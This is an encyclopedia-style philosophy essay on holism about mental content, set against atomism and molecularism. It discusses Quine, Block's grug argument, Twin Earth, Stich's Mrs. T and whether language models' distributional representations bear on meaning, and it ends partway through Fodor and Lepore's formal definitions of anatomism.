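# Holism about mental content, and whether internal states can fix what they represent

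## What mental content is, and three views of what fixes it

Mental content is what a mental state is about, or how it represents the world as being. The belief that squirrels climb trees has the content that squirrels climb trees, and it is true if they do and false if they don't. Philosophers of mind agree on roughly this much, but they disagree about what gives a particular state its content. Holists think each state's content depends on its relations to all, or nearly all, of the other states in the same system. Atomists think a state can have its content regardless of which other contentful states the system has. Molecularists think a state's content depends on only a small, fixed set of other states.

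Much of this debate began as a debate about language, and its literature moves freely between word meanings and the contents of thoughts. Ned Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, treats the two as aspects of a single view. Kirk Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, keeps them apart, because two people can apparently speak the same language and still have different beliefs. A doctrine about what their words mean need not settle what happens to the contents of their thoughts when they disagree. Holism about content is a doctrine about thoughts, though words are often easier to use as examples.

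### Vehicles, contents and attitudes

A *vehicle* is the physical state that carries a content, such as a pattern of neural activity or a row of charges in a memory chip. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Frances Egan uses an adding machine to distinguish vehicle from content. One mapping groups the machine's physical states into symbols, so that a certain setting counts as the numeral "2". Another mapping assigns numbers to the symbols. The machine adds if the states that map to 2 and 3 cause it to go into the state that maps to 5, and likewise for other pairs of numbers. The causal relations hold only among the vehicles, and the numbers are part of the interpretation.

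The same vehicle can have different contents. The numeral "10", for example, stands for ten in decimal notation and for two in binary. Different vehicles can also have the same content, since an English speaker and a German speaker can presumably share a thought about squirrels although their words for squirrels look nothing alike. So the fact that an internal state survives a change in the system does not show that its content survived too.

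Content also differs from the attitude someone takes to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most philosophers treat belief as one of several attitudes that a subject can have toward a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. If one person believes that there is a squirrel in the attic, her neighbour fears that there is, and her son hopes that there is, their attitudes differ but have the same content. A state is plausibly a belief rather than a wish because of its role in the mind. In Block's example, believing that one will win the lottery leads to test-driving a Ferrari, while merely wanting to win does not. It is much more contentious whether a state's role in the mind also settles what it is about.

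A further distinction is between the content of a thought and the thing the thought picks out. W. V. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) uses an example from Gottlob Frege. "The Evening Star" and "the Morning Star" both name the planet Venus, but it took astronomical observation to establish this, so the two names do not seem to have the same meaning. Some atomists resist this inference. Jerry Fodor, for example, took meaning to consist only in what a thought refers to.

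### The concept *squirrel* on each view

Take the concept *squirrel*, the element that the beliefs "squirrels climb trees" and "squirrels are animals" have in common.

For an atomist, the concept of a squirrel is about squirrels because of some direct link between the concept and squirrels, for instance that squirrels reliably bring it to mind. Knowing about trees and animals may help a person spot a squirrel, but that knowledge is no part of what makes the concept about squirrels. Fodor even held that a mind could have exactly one belief. Atomism fits a picture of beliefs as sentences on a chalkboard, where the presence of one sentence does not depend on which others are written there.

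A molecularist thinks that a few links matter. Perhaps having the concept *squirrel* requires being ready to infer "that is an animal" from "that is a squirrel". Someone who wrongly thinks that squirrels lay eggs would then still be thinking about squirrels, but someone who takes "squirrel" to name a kind of screwdriver would not. Block's examples are "bachelor", which a molecularist might explain as "man who has never married", and "and", which might be explained by the inferences from "p and q" to each of its parts and back again. Because only a few inferences are required, people with very different theories of the world can all make them and so share the concept.

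Holists think content depends on more than a few links between concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) traces a chain of links from "squirrel" to "animal" to "koala" to "Australia". There are also negative links, since anyone who understands "squirrel" will infer that a squirrel is not a building. If all such links help to fix content, then no concept in the system is wholly insulated from any other, and a change in what someone thinks about koalas might affect the content of their thoughts about squirrels.

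This example is adapted from one about salmon and whales in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Ani and Sanjay both believe that squirrels are animals. Sanjay also knows that sponges are animals, but Ani thinks they are plants. The atomist says that Ani and Sanjay have the same belief about squirrels. The molecularist agrees, unless the status of sponges is somehow among the few things that matter to the content of that belief. The holist says that their beliefs about squirrels differ, perhaps only slightly, even though both would express them in the same words.

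### Claims that go by the name of holism

"Holism" covers at least three claims of very different strength, and a good deal of the argument about it comes from sliding between them.

The weakest is that *a system with one content must have many*. Fodor and Ernest Lepore define holistic properties this way in their 1992 book: if anything has such a property, lots of other things must have it too. Being a letter works a little like this, since a mark counts as a letter only as a member of an alphabet. Donald Davidson relied on a similar requirement when he argued that animals without language have no beliefs. He thought a belief about a tree requires a network of other beliefs, and that a dog's mental life is too thin to support one. A dog may not know, for example, that trees have roots or need water. He therefore denied that a dog barking up a tree after a squirrel believes the squirrel is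 in the tree, though it seems natural to say so. Critics reply that dogs know plenty about trees, much of it by smell, and that a person can believe boron is a chemical element while knowing almost nothing else about boron. Even if Davidson was right about the dog, that doesn't settle whether two people can share a belief, because a mind might need many beliefs to have any, but it may hardly matter which ones.

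Another claim is that *each content depends on the others*. Ludwig points out that this claim concerns interdependence, while the previous one concerned only number, and that neither implies the other. He also insists that each content must depend on every other, where some writers would require only that it depend on some others. If the belief that squirrels climb trees depended only on beliefs about trees and climbing, that would be molecularism.

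The strongest claim is that any difference in belief makes a difference to content throughout the system. Ludwig states it using Q(t), the set of all the thoughts a person has at time t. A thought the person has at t can be the same as one they have at a later time t′ only if Q(t) = Q(t′). Adding or dropping a single belief therefore replaces every thought in the set with a different one.

The strongest claim follows from interdependence on Ludwig's reading, because he takes interdependence to mean that each content can be what it is only if every other content is what it is. On a looser reading, the facts that fix any one content include facts about all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the strongest claim does not follow from this looser kind of dependence alone. A change in the facts that fix a content need not change the content, unless every difference in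 those facts makes a difference to the result (in mathematical terms, unless the function from the facts to the content is one-to-one). The winner of an election, for example, depends on all the votes, yet one voter can usually switch sides without changing who wins. To get the strongest claim from the looser reading, a holist would probably need a worked-out theory of how content comes from use, on which content, unlike an election result, changes with any change in the facts that fix it.

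The strongest claim is the most disputed, because it gives rise to the alleged instability of content that Fodor and Lepore raised as an objection to holists. Ludwig doubts that anyone has ever seriously held it. His doubt may go slightly too far, since Block, who thinks there is good reason to be a holist about one kind of content, concedes to Fodor and Lepore that any particular type of holistic state will exist "only rarely and transiently".

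People sometimes also use "holism" for the harmless idea that what a person does because of one belief depends on her other beliefs and desires. Someone who thinks there is a squirrel in the attic will set a trap only if she wants it gone and thinks traps work. This is true on anyone's view, including the atomist's, and as Ludwig says, it does not restrict which attitudes a person can have together.

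### Truth by meaning, and evidence for whole theories

A molecularist has to explain why the link from *squirrel* to *animal* belongs to the concept and the link from *squirrel* to *acorn* does not. The obvious tool is the distinction between analytic sentences, whose truth depends only on the meanings of their words, and synthetic ones, whose truth also depends on the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) illustrates it with "ophthalmologists are doctors" and "ophthalmologists are rich"; "squirrels are animals" and "squirrels bury acorns" might be another such pair. Quine argued that nobody had managed to draw this line. Logical truths like "no unmarried man is married" stay true however one reinterprets "man" and "married". Quine's main target was sentences like "no bachelor is married", which become logical truths only when one replaces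 "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man". Analyticity of this kind therefore depends on synonymy, and Quine could find no suitable basis for synonymy. Dictionary definitions only report synonymies that already exist in usage. A writer who introduces an abbreviation does create a synonym, but few words enter the language that way. And it is circular to say that two terms are synonymous when the sentence equating them is analytic. Quine concluded that belief in the distinction was "a metaphysical article of faith". In recent decades philosophers have grown more hopeful about rescuing some version of the distinction, though this is still controversial.

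Quine's other contribution was *confirmation holism*, the thesis that statements about the world face "the tribunal of sense experience not individually but only as a corporate body". Suppose a naturalist believes that no squirrels live on a certain island, and then sees a bushy tail vanish up a pine. She can give up the belief, or she can decide that the animal was a marten or someone's escaped pet, or that she was mistaken about what she saw in bad light. The sighting conflicts with a group of her beliefs as a whole and does not determine which of them she must give up. Quine argued that one can hold on to any statement by making drastic enough changes elsewhere, and that no statement is immune to revision, not even a law of logic. In practice people prefer to disturb the whole system as little as possible, which is why an odd sighting on an island leads them to revise their beliefs about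 squirrels and not about arithmetic. Confirmation holism is a thesis about evidence, and it leads to a thesis about meaning only with a further premise. The best-known such premise is the logical positivists' doctrine that the meaning of a sentence is its method of verification.

### Twin Earth, and narrow and wide content

So far the candidates for what fixes content have mostly been a state's relations to other states. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth story is the standard reason for thinking that such internal relations cannot fix content by themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* describes a planet exactly like Earth as it was in about 1750, down to a duplicate of every inhabitant, except that in place of water, H2O, it has a liquid with another microstructure, "XYZ", which looks and tastes the same, fills the lakes and falls as rain. Oscar lives on Earth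 and Twin Oscar is his duplicate. Neither knows any modern chemistry, and both accept the sentence "water is wet". Putnam argued that Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O and Twin Oscar's does not, since Twin Oscar has never seen or touched any H2O or spoken to anyone who has. Others extended the argument from words to thoughts. Although the two men are the same inside, Oscar believes that water is wet, while Twin Oscar believes something about XYZ.

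The example has a well-known flaw. Human bodies are mostly water, so Twin Oscar could not be an exact duplicate. Putnam's other cases, which use aluminium and molybdenum or beeches and elms, avoid this problem. Squirrels would work equally well if the twin planet had a tree-climbing animal of entirely separate descent that nobody on either planet could tell from a squirrel by looking.

*Narrow content* depends only on what is inside the individual, so exact duplicates must share it. *Wide content* (also called "broad") depends partly on the individual's surroundings or history. If Putnam's argument works, the ordinary content of Oscar's belief is wide. Tyler Burge argued that the social environment matters in the same way. In his example, a man falsely believes he has arthritis in his thigh, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. Had he grown up, internally just the same, in a community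 that used "arthritis" for rheumatoid ailments in general, he would have had a different belief, which could have been true.

Externalists, who hold that content is at least often wide, are in the majority, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*. Gabriel Segal defends narrow content by pointing out that people have had concepts of witches and of phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists wrongly believed in. Nothing in the environment corresponded to these concepts, yet they helped explain what people said and did. Many philosophers take a middle course and allow that a belief can have both wide and narrow content.

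This matters for holism because changes in belief seem likely to affect the two kinds of content differently. An atomist who connects *squirrel* to actual squirrels is describing wide content, and that connection can remain while a person learns any number of facts about koalas. Narrow content depends only on what is inside the system. Block thinks that narrow content, if it exists, is probably holistic and may well change whenever someone learns substantial new information.

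### The internal states of a language model

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are neural networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes systems of this general type as having activation that flows through a series of nodes joined by adjustable connection weights. The *weights* are numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts gradually until the network does its task well. They then stay the same across conversations unless someone trains the model further. The *activations* are the numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes a particular text, and they are computed anew for every context. The activations at the word "squirrel" after "she fed the grey" will differ from those at the same word after "he likes to", where it is a verb. Either the weights or the activations could be a vehicle of content. The weights are something like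 the beliefs a person keeps while asleep, and the activations are something like the thought she is having now, although the comparison is rough because the same weights help process text on many unrelated subjects.

### What "still believes" could mean

Suppose a person reads a book about koalas, or a company trains a model on new documents, and someone reports that the person or model still believes that squirrels climb trees. Normally this means that the system believes now what it believed before, which requires a content that has stayed the same. It could also mean only that the system would give the same answer if asked, or that some internal vehicle is still there. On the strongest form of holism, no such report is ever true in the normal sense once anything else has changed. In Ludwig's words, nobody could come to believe that q and "still believe that p". Reports about values face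 the same problem, since to value honesty is to have an attitude toward something, and what counts as honesty for a given system presumably depends on what it thinks about lies, promises and tact. If content shifts whenever anything else shifts, what does it mean to say that a system "still believes p" or "still values x"?

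## The case for holism

Most philosophers who accept holism do so because they think it follows from some other view, such as one about evidence or about what a mental state is, rather than because they find it attractive in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls arguments from such views direct, and contrasts them with indirect arguments, which try to rule out atomism and molecularism. Holists have to rely mainly on the direct arguments, because ruling out both rivals shows at most that the facts that fix contents depend on one another. An election result depends on all the votes, but changing one vote need not change the result. Similarly, dependence among the facts that fix contents is not enough to establish the strongest form of holism.

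### Meaning as method of confirmation

The oldest route puts the logical positivists' account of meaning together with Quine's account of evidence.

1. What a statement means is its method of confirmation, that is, which experiences would count for it and which against it.
2. No experience counts for or against a statement except in combination with many other statements.
3. So no statement has a meaning apart from those other statements.

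Carl Hempel drew a similar conclusion in 1950. He held that a statement's meaning is reflected in its logical relations to all the other statements in the language. For the naturalist who glimpsed a bushy tail on the island, the meaning of "no squirrels live here" would just be what counts for and against it, so her views about martens would help to fix what she means.

The argument is valid, but few philosophers now accept premise 1. People seem to understand "a squirrel sat on this rock ten thousand years ago" without any idea of how to confirm it. Premise 2 is more plausible, but it covers only "many other statements". A holist who wants to include the whole language needs an argument that beliefs about koalas also bear on the tail in the pine.

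### Words that people learn together

Another route begins with how people learn a science.

1. To know what a theoretical word means is to know how to use it.
2. A student learns to use "force", "mass" and related words together, by learning how they relate to one another, because none of them has a definition in words she already understood.
3. So what "force" means depends on its relations to the other words of the theory.

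Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, supports premise 2 with the example of his first physics course. He met "energy", "momentum", "acceleration" and "mass" all at once, and never learned definitions of them in terms he already knew. He learned some relations among the new words, a few between new words and old ones, and, most importantly, how to get the right numbers when a question used the new words. A definition such as "force is mass times acceleration" doesn't help someone who doesn't know what mass is, and rearranging the equation to define mass requires already knowing what force is.

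Block uses the physics course to answer an argument of Fodor's. Fodor held that people learn a word by guessing at its definition in terms they already have. But hardly any English words have proper definitions, so Fodor concluded that for nearly every word, the learner must already have an innate mental symbol with the same meaning. Block points out that this would include "zipper", "transistor" and "meson", and that we can hardly have evolved symbols for those. He proposes instead that a person learns a new word when it comes to have the right function in her thinking, which doesn't require guessing at a definition.

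Block's classroom argument supports interdependence within a theory, but not across a whole mind. Mechanics ties "force" to "mass" and "acceleration", but not to unrelated words such as "koala". An atomist could also accept everything Block says about the classroom and deny that it concerns meaning. Perhaps the relations among the words only help the student connect her thoughts to force, and are not part of what "force" means. Block expects the objection that he has replaced the theory of meaning with the psychology of learning. He replies that an account of what something is ought to bear on what it is to learn it. For example, someone who thinks philosophy is the analysis of concepts will have a different idea of what learning philosophy involves from someone who thinks it is a kind of history.

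### Functional roles in a whole mind

Functionalists say that a mental state is the state it is because of its causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. On this view, pain is roughly the state that injury causes and that leads to wincing, complaining and wanting it to stop. Block shows how functionalism can lead to holism.

1. What makes a mental state the state it is is its role in the whole mind.
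2. A theory of the whole mind has to include every difference in stimuli or responses that can matter mentally.
3. Whether a person in pain says "damn" or "darn" can matter mentally, since someone can have a policy of saying one rather than the other.
4. So if your pains lead to "darn" and mine lead to "damn", our pains have different roles and are different states.
5. Our desires to avoid pain get their roles partly from their relations to pain, so they differ too, and so do the beliefs that interact with those desires, and so on.
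6. So you and I share no mental states.

The obvious reply is that the theory is too fine-grained and should leave out people's choice of swear words. Block asked how to decide what else to leave out, and which of pain's causes and effects make it pain. Putnam suggested looking for a standard form that a computational description of pain could take. William Lycan and Georges Rey suggested building functional theories at several levels of detail, one of which would not distinguish "damn" from "darn". Block concluded that years of discussion had not produced even a proposal for something functional that all pains, and only pains, have in common. He added that success with pain might not carry over to beliefs. To say which causes and effects make a belief the belief that squirrels climb trees, one would apparently have to separate the inferences that belong to the meaning of "squirrel" from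 those that don't.

The weak point is the move from premise 2 to the definition of pain. A complete theory of a car includes the radio, but we can say what a brake is without mentioning radios. Perhaps nobody has yet done the same for pain, but that is as much a reason to keep trying as to give up on the idea of shared pains.

### Inferential role and the missing line

The most discussed route to holism concerns inference. A state's *inferential role* (also called its conceptual role) is the pattern of inferences into and out of it. This is only part of what the state does. Block compares it to the culinary role of herring, which includes how herring affect and are affected by human dining, but not whether they sometimes amuse penguins.

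The idea works well for logical words. Suppose a mind contains the internal sentence FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. On Block's account, the arrow means "if … then" because of how the sentence tends to interact with others, and it can have this role without anyone defining it. Together with FELIX IS A CAT, the sentence tends to produce FELIX IS AN ANIMAL, and together with FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL, it tends to produce FELIX IS NOT A CAT. When the question arises whether Felix is an animal, it tends to set off a search for FELIX IS A CAT.

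Words like "tiger" are harder. Suppose one person infers that something is dangerous from the fact that it is a tiger, and another person doesn't. Do their concepts differ in content? Many people feel that a disagreement over whether tigers are animals would be of another kind, but it is hard to say why without the analytic/synthetic distinction. Yet if only the inferences that look true by definition count towards content, and "is probably able to purr" does not, then "cat" has the same content as "dog". This is a reason to count more inferences, and holists argue that once some are counted, there is nowhere to stop.

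1. Some of the inferences that a person makes with a concept help to fix its content.
2. There is no principled line between these inferences and the rest, because it would have to be the line between the analytic and the synthetic, and there is no such line.
3. So all of the inferences that a person makes with a concept help to fix its content.

Atomists reject premise 1, and many molecularists reject premise 2. But Block, who has more sympathy for holism than most, thinks the argument is fallacious even if both premises are true. A bald man can have a few hairs, and there is no principled line between how many hairs a bald man has and how many other men have, but it does not follow that everyone is bald. Similarly, the inference from "squirrel" to "animal" could help fix content while the inference from "squirrel" to "was in my attic last Tuesday" does not, even if there is no definite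 answer for many inferences in between.

This reply seems right, and it lets the molecularist say that the boundary is vague. But Block thinks the argument still has some merit. With baldness, people at least know that they are counting hairs. A molecularist who has given up on analytic truths needs some other reason to put "animal" on one side of the boundary and "attic" on the other, even roughly.

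Block also notices that the attack on analyticity can threaten holism. If only analytic inferences can help to fix content, and nothing is analytic, then no inferences fix content and atomism is right. A holist therefore has to say that an inference can help to fix content without being true by meaning. Block does this by making the holism about narrow content, which duplicates share whatever their surroundings. He imagines a Twin Earth where "water" refers to H2O, as it does here, but water is very rare and most of the things people call "liquids" are really fine-grained solids that look liquid. "Water is a liquid" is false when the people there say it. So even the best candidate for an inference that defines "water" can lead from truth to falsehood, depending on the environment, while what is inside people's heads stays the same. On this view, narrow contents by themselves are neither true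 nor false, so the inferences that fix them can't be true by meaning.

### Bruce, Walter and "grug"

Block (1995), in *An Argument for Holism*, offers an argument that does not start from any theory of what narrow content is. Critics usually accuse holists of being committed to something absurd, and Block simply adopts the absurd-sounding thing as his definition. Holism, in this paper, is the doctrine that any substantial difference in the beliefs a person would express with a word requires a difference in the word's content. The argument descends from one of Putnam's, and Hartry Field had arrived at a similar version in an unpublished paper. Block uses five premises:

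- *Narrowness*: narrow content depends only on what is inside the body. This is just a definition.
- *Difference*: if a person at one time has substantially different beliefs associated with two words, such as "cat" and "dog", the words differ in narrow content for her.
- *Explanation*: the main purpose of narrow content is to help explain psychology.
- *Incomplete understanding*: a person can have a concept while understanding it only partly, like Burge's man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh.
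- *Inter/intra*: sameness of narrow content between two people is the same relation as sameness of narrow content within one person.

Bruce and Walter are twins who grow up in different parts of a country called Ruritania. Their dialects are just like English except that "grug" means beer where Bruce lives and whiskey where Walter lives. At age 10 the boys are exact duplicates. Each knows that grug is a brownish liquid, that grown-ups like to drink it at parties and act funny afterwards, and that it would be odd to have it with breakfast. Neither has learned anything about the difference between beer and whiskey.

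By 12 they know more. Bruce knows that what his neighbours call "grug" is beer, that it is cheap, that it comes in small cans and that more than six of them make people very drunk. Walter knows that what his neighbours call "grug" is whiskey, that it is expensive, that it comes in litre bottles and that one glass knocks you out. Each has also learned the other dialect, so each boy now has two words "grug", one for beer and one for whiskey. They agree about both drinks, except that Bruce thinks of the whiskey word as "theirs" and Walter thinks of it as "ours". The argument then runs:

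1. At 10, Bruce's "grug" has the same narrow content as Walter's "grug", because the boys are duplicates.
2. At 12, Bruce's word for beer differs in narrow content from his word for whiskey, just as "cat" differs from "dog" for most people.
3. At 12, Bruce's word for whiskey has the same narrow content as Walter's word for whiskey, because the boys are alike in everything relevant to it.
4. So at 12, Bruce's word for beer differs in narrow content from Walter's word for whiskey. But these are the boys' home words, the same two that matched at 10.
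5. So at least one of the home words has changed its narrow content. Since the case is symmetrical, both have.

The boys learned only ordinary things between the ages of 10 and 12. Block remarks that reading the *New York Times* can produce this kind of change in a single sitting.

Block can't argue that the home words differ at 12 because the boys have such different beliefs about them, since that would assume what he is trying to prove, namely that differences of belief make differences of content between people or over time. He instead supports step 2 with a kind of confusion that only arises inside one head. Someone who accepts both "pandas are cute" and "pandas are not cute" is confused in this way, but someone who accepts "pandas are cute" and "cats are not cute" isn't. Block pictures a mind as keeping files, where "is cute" and "is not cute" conflict only if they are in the same file.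 Bruce keeps beer and whiskey in different files, so his two words differ in narrow content. Two files can be distinct even if they hold the same information. Block once knew that there were two animals called "panda" but knew nothing that would tell them apart, and he still had two panda files.

Block considers other ways to avoid this conclusion. Fodor had suggested that learning what a thing really is changes one's narrow concept of it, while learning other facts about it doesn't. But the twins learn about prices and packaging, not that beer is brewed from malt or that whiskey is distilled from grain. One might also object to step 3, since the boys differ over whose word is whose, and this can affect what they do. If someone tells them that an army has invaded the part of the country where "grug" means whiskey, Walter will worry about his house and Bruce won't. Block attributes this difference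 to "our" and "their", not to "grug".

Field accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but rejects *inter/intra*. Within one person at one time, two words differ in narrow content if they go with two files, whatever the files contain. Different people share no files, and step 3 matches the boys' words by comparing their beliefs. If these are different relations, step 4 can't combine them to reach a conclusion about a single thing called narrow content. Block's own defence of step 2 makes this objection harder to dismiss, because he showed there how little the difference between Bruce's two words has to do with belief. He concedes that although one can always join two relations into one, this doesn't show that they belong to one kind. For example, one can define a relation that holds between two actions if the same person did both or if two cousins did them.

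The argument shows that narrow content is holistic if it exists and there is only one kind of it. If there is more than one kind, then "maybe holism is true but it loses its sting", because common-sense worries about changing one's mind were never about several kinds of content. A philosopher who finds holistic narrow content intolerable can instead conclude that there is no narrow content at all. The boys' "grug" changes because they learn a good deal about grug, but nothing in the story shows that their "squirrel" has changed too.

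### Mrs. T and McKinley

The grug argument is about contents as a theorist might define them, but Stephen Stich looked at how people ordinarily decide what someone believes. In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, he describes Mrs. T, a woman who worked for his family when he was a child. She had followed politics closely as a young woman, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. First she forgot recent events, later the difference between the Senate and the House, and eventually who George Washington was. Some weeks before her death, Stich asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she answered that he had been assassinated. But she could not say whether McKinley was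 alive or dead. She didn't know what an assassination was, whether people who are assassinated die, what dying is, or whether she had died herself.

Did she still believe that McKinley was assassinated? Nearly everyone Stich asked said clearly that she did not.

Stich argues against the view that a belief is a sentence in the head, and that what makes it that particular belief is what it would cause in combination with other states. He supposes that Mrs. T's illness erased most of her mental sentences but left her reasoning intact. The sentence "McKinley was assassinated" remains. If someone restored the others, it would interact with them exactly as it did when she was young. The view therefore implies that she still has the belief, whatever people say. So the case is a problem for some inferential role theorists as well as for atomists. It seems to matter which other beliefs a person actually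 has, and not just which inferences she would draw if she had them.

Stich's other cases are less extreme. He imagines a contemporary, Paul, who acquires a single sentence from the physics of the distant future, "Hydrogen atoms are single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers", and nothing else of the theory. Paul doesn't share the future physicists' belief, and it is doubtful that he has a belief at all. When Stich's eight-year-old son says that E = mc², Stich is strongly inclined to think the boy's belief is quite different from a physicist's. In another case, the future physicists say that the *Hindenburg* airship exploded because it was full of hydrogen. When Stich asked people whether these physicists believe what we believe, most felt like answering both yes and no.

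Mrs. T is good evidence that people attribute beliefs partly on the basis of other beliefs, but weaker evidence for holism. A molecularist can say that the link from "assassinated" to "dead" is one of the few that matter to the belief's content, and that Mrs. T lost it. Her decline was also gradual. If attributions depended on every belief, she would have stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated as soon as she forgot some unrelated fact, which would be an odd thing to say. An atomist can say that she kept the belief but could no longer do anything with it, though this contradicts what nearly everyone says. Stich himself warns that people's judgments about such examples shift with the way one asks, and he doubts that ordinary talk of belief involves things called contents at all. On his view, to ascribe a content to a belief is just to describe it in a certain way. Interpretationists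 such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett have their own answer to whether this leaves a further fact about what Mrs. T believed.

### Meaning as distribution across a corpus

The October 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a newer direct argument, which comes from computational linguistics. The *distributional hypothesis* says that words similar in meaning occur in similar surroundings across a large body of text, or corpus. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, illustrate it with made-up counts of how often three words appear near three others:

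| | "paws" | "bark" | "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| "cat" | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| "bird" | 0 | 10 | 47 |

Each row is a *vector*, a list of numbers that picks out a point in a space, here with three dimensions. One common measure of how similar two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them, which for counts like these runs from 0 to 1. It comes to about 0.61 for "dog" and "cat" and about 0.06 for "cat" and "bird". Now suppose that someone adds forty passages in which cats sharpen their claws on the bark of trees. The entry for "cat" and "bark" goes up to 44, the similarity of "cat" to "dog" rises to about 0.97, and its similarity to "bird" rises to about 0.17. Nobody has written anything new about dogs or birds, but both words now stand in a different relation to "cat". (The example also shows how crude a count of this kind is, since it mixes up two senses of "bark".)

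The argument for holism is short.

1. The meaning of a word is its distribution across a corpus.
2. A word's distribution consists of its relations to the other words in the corpus.
3. So the meaning of a word consists of its relations to the other words in the corpus.

Real systems are more complicated. Word2vec (2013) trains a small neural network to predict a missing word from its neighbours, and uses the resulting connection weights as word vectors. Language models also adjust each word's vector to the text around it. Grindrod and colleagues argue that this approach is still fundamentally distributional, because the model starts from vectors that capture how words are distributed. They also measured how far such vectors shift as a corpus grows, and found that the vectors changed less for words used frequently and consistently.

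Premise 1 is the doubtful one. The success of language models shows that a great deal about meaning can be recovered from distribution. This might be because distribution gives words their meanings, or because people choose where to use words based on what the words already mean. In the second case, a distributional model would be recovering meanings that come from some other source. Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and set it aside. Grindrod's later paper *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (2026) describes the distributional approach as a working hypothesis, and openly assumes that language models interpret the sentences they receive, or can at least serve as a scientific model of something that does. The argument also falls short of holism about thought, because a corpus contains many people's writing. Even if it fixes the shared meanings of their words, it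 need not fix the contents of any one person's beliefs.

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think that language models support inferential role more directly. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because meaning comes from the relations among a system's internal states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), summarizing their view, notes that many human concepts, such as *justice*, *prime number* and *quark*, have no direct basis in perception. This is a reply to the common objection that a system trained only on text has no contact with the things it writes about. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) provides some evidence that models learn the right relations, reporting that the relations among concepts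 in models trained to predict text approximate those among human concepts.

This would show that the models have contents like ours only if such relations are enough for content, which critics deny. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) grants that models have systematic relations among their representations, but objects that human inferential roles rest on bodily experience and social norms that the models lack. Even Vladimír Havlík, who favours an inferential account of language models in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), admits that inferentialism too requires meanings to have some grounding in interaction with the world. And according to *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), anyone who defends the models this way must give up the widely held assumptions that the meanings of words in public languages involve the things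 they apply to and that a community's conventions settle those meanings. These assumptions are easiest to give up for words like "and" and "not", which don't refer to things in the world, and much harder to give up for words like "squirrel", which do.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, make the most detailed case, using Robert Brandom's inferentialism. Brandom treats material inferences as basic. These are steps such as the one from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit", which people accept without first adding a premise that all apples are fruit. Arai and Tsugawa think that language models pick up inferences in the same way, from patterns of use and without explicit rules of logic. They also point out that a model learns from "all bachelors are unmarried" and "brown cows are dangerous" by the same process, and that the text doesn't mark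 the first as true by meaning and the second as a claim about the world. They take this to support Quine's doubts about the distinction between these two kinds of truth. The support is slight, because children also hear both kinds of sentence without labels, and two things can differ even if people or models learn them in the same way.

Brandom's theory also requires more than the right patterns of inference. For Brandom, to mean something is to take part in a practice in which speakers hold one another to account for what they say, and only rational beings can do that. Arai and Tsugawa suggest that training on human ratings can serve as the norms of this practice, with a bad rating as a kind of sanction, but they leave open on what grounds a language model would count as rational. Brandom also builds his account from whole propositions, which are discrete, whereas a language model computes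 with continuous vectors. Arai and Tsugawa say they do not know whether anyone can reconcile the two.

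## Fodor and Lepore's arguments against holism

Fodor and Lepore's *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992) prompted much of the later debate. Its main conclusions are that nobody has given a good argument for holism and that accepting holism would be costly, which is less than saying that holism is false. The book remarks more than once that its authors do not much mind whether atomists, molecularists or holists win. LePore (1996), in *Reflexions sobre l'holisme*, admits that this may have been disingenuous in Fodor's case but says that it was true in his own. (His name appears both with and without the capital P.)

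### Atomic, anatomic and holistic properties

A property is *atomic* if one thing could have it without anything else having it. Being a rock is atomic, because a world could contain just one rock. A property is *anatomic*, meaning "not atomic", if nothing can have it unless at least one other thing has it too. Being a sibling is anatomic, because a world could contain exactly two siblings but not exactly one. A property is *holistic* if nothing can have it unless many other things have it, as with being a member of a crowd.

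Fodor and Lepore ask which of these describes having content, or in other words, whether there could be a mind with exactly one thought. Atomists say there could. Lepore counts the British empiricists, the logical positivists and Fodor as atomists, and Michael Dummett and, if Lepore understands him correctly, Block as molecularists. His holists include Quine, Davidson, Dennett, Putnam, and almost everyone who works in artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology.

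Having some content or other might be anatomic, but having one particular content probably isn't, since it seems possible for just one sentence anywhere to express the proposition that squirrels climb trees. Fodor and Lepore therefore add a claim about translation. A holist about translation thinks that if a language has a sentence that translates one sentence of English, it must have sentences that translate many others. This is a strong claim, because it means that a language must either come fairly close to English in what it can express or share nothing with it.

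### Weak and strong anatomism

Let p be the proposition that squirrels climb trees. Someone who thinks that nobody could believe p and nothing else might mean either of two things:

- *Weak anatomism*: everyone who believes p must have some other beliefs.
- *Strong anatomism*: there are particular beliefs that everyone who believes p must have.

The difference is easier to see in symbols. B(x, p) means "x believes p", □ means "necessarily", ∀x means "for every thinker x" and ∃q means "there is a proposition q".

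- Weak: □∀x (B(x, p) → ∃q (q ≠ p ∧ B(x, q)))
- Strong: ∃q (q ≠ p ∧ □∀x (B(x, p) → B(x, q)))

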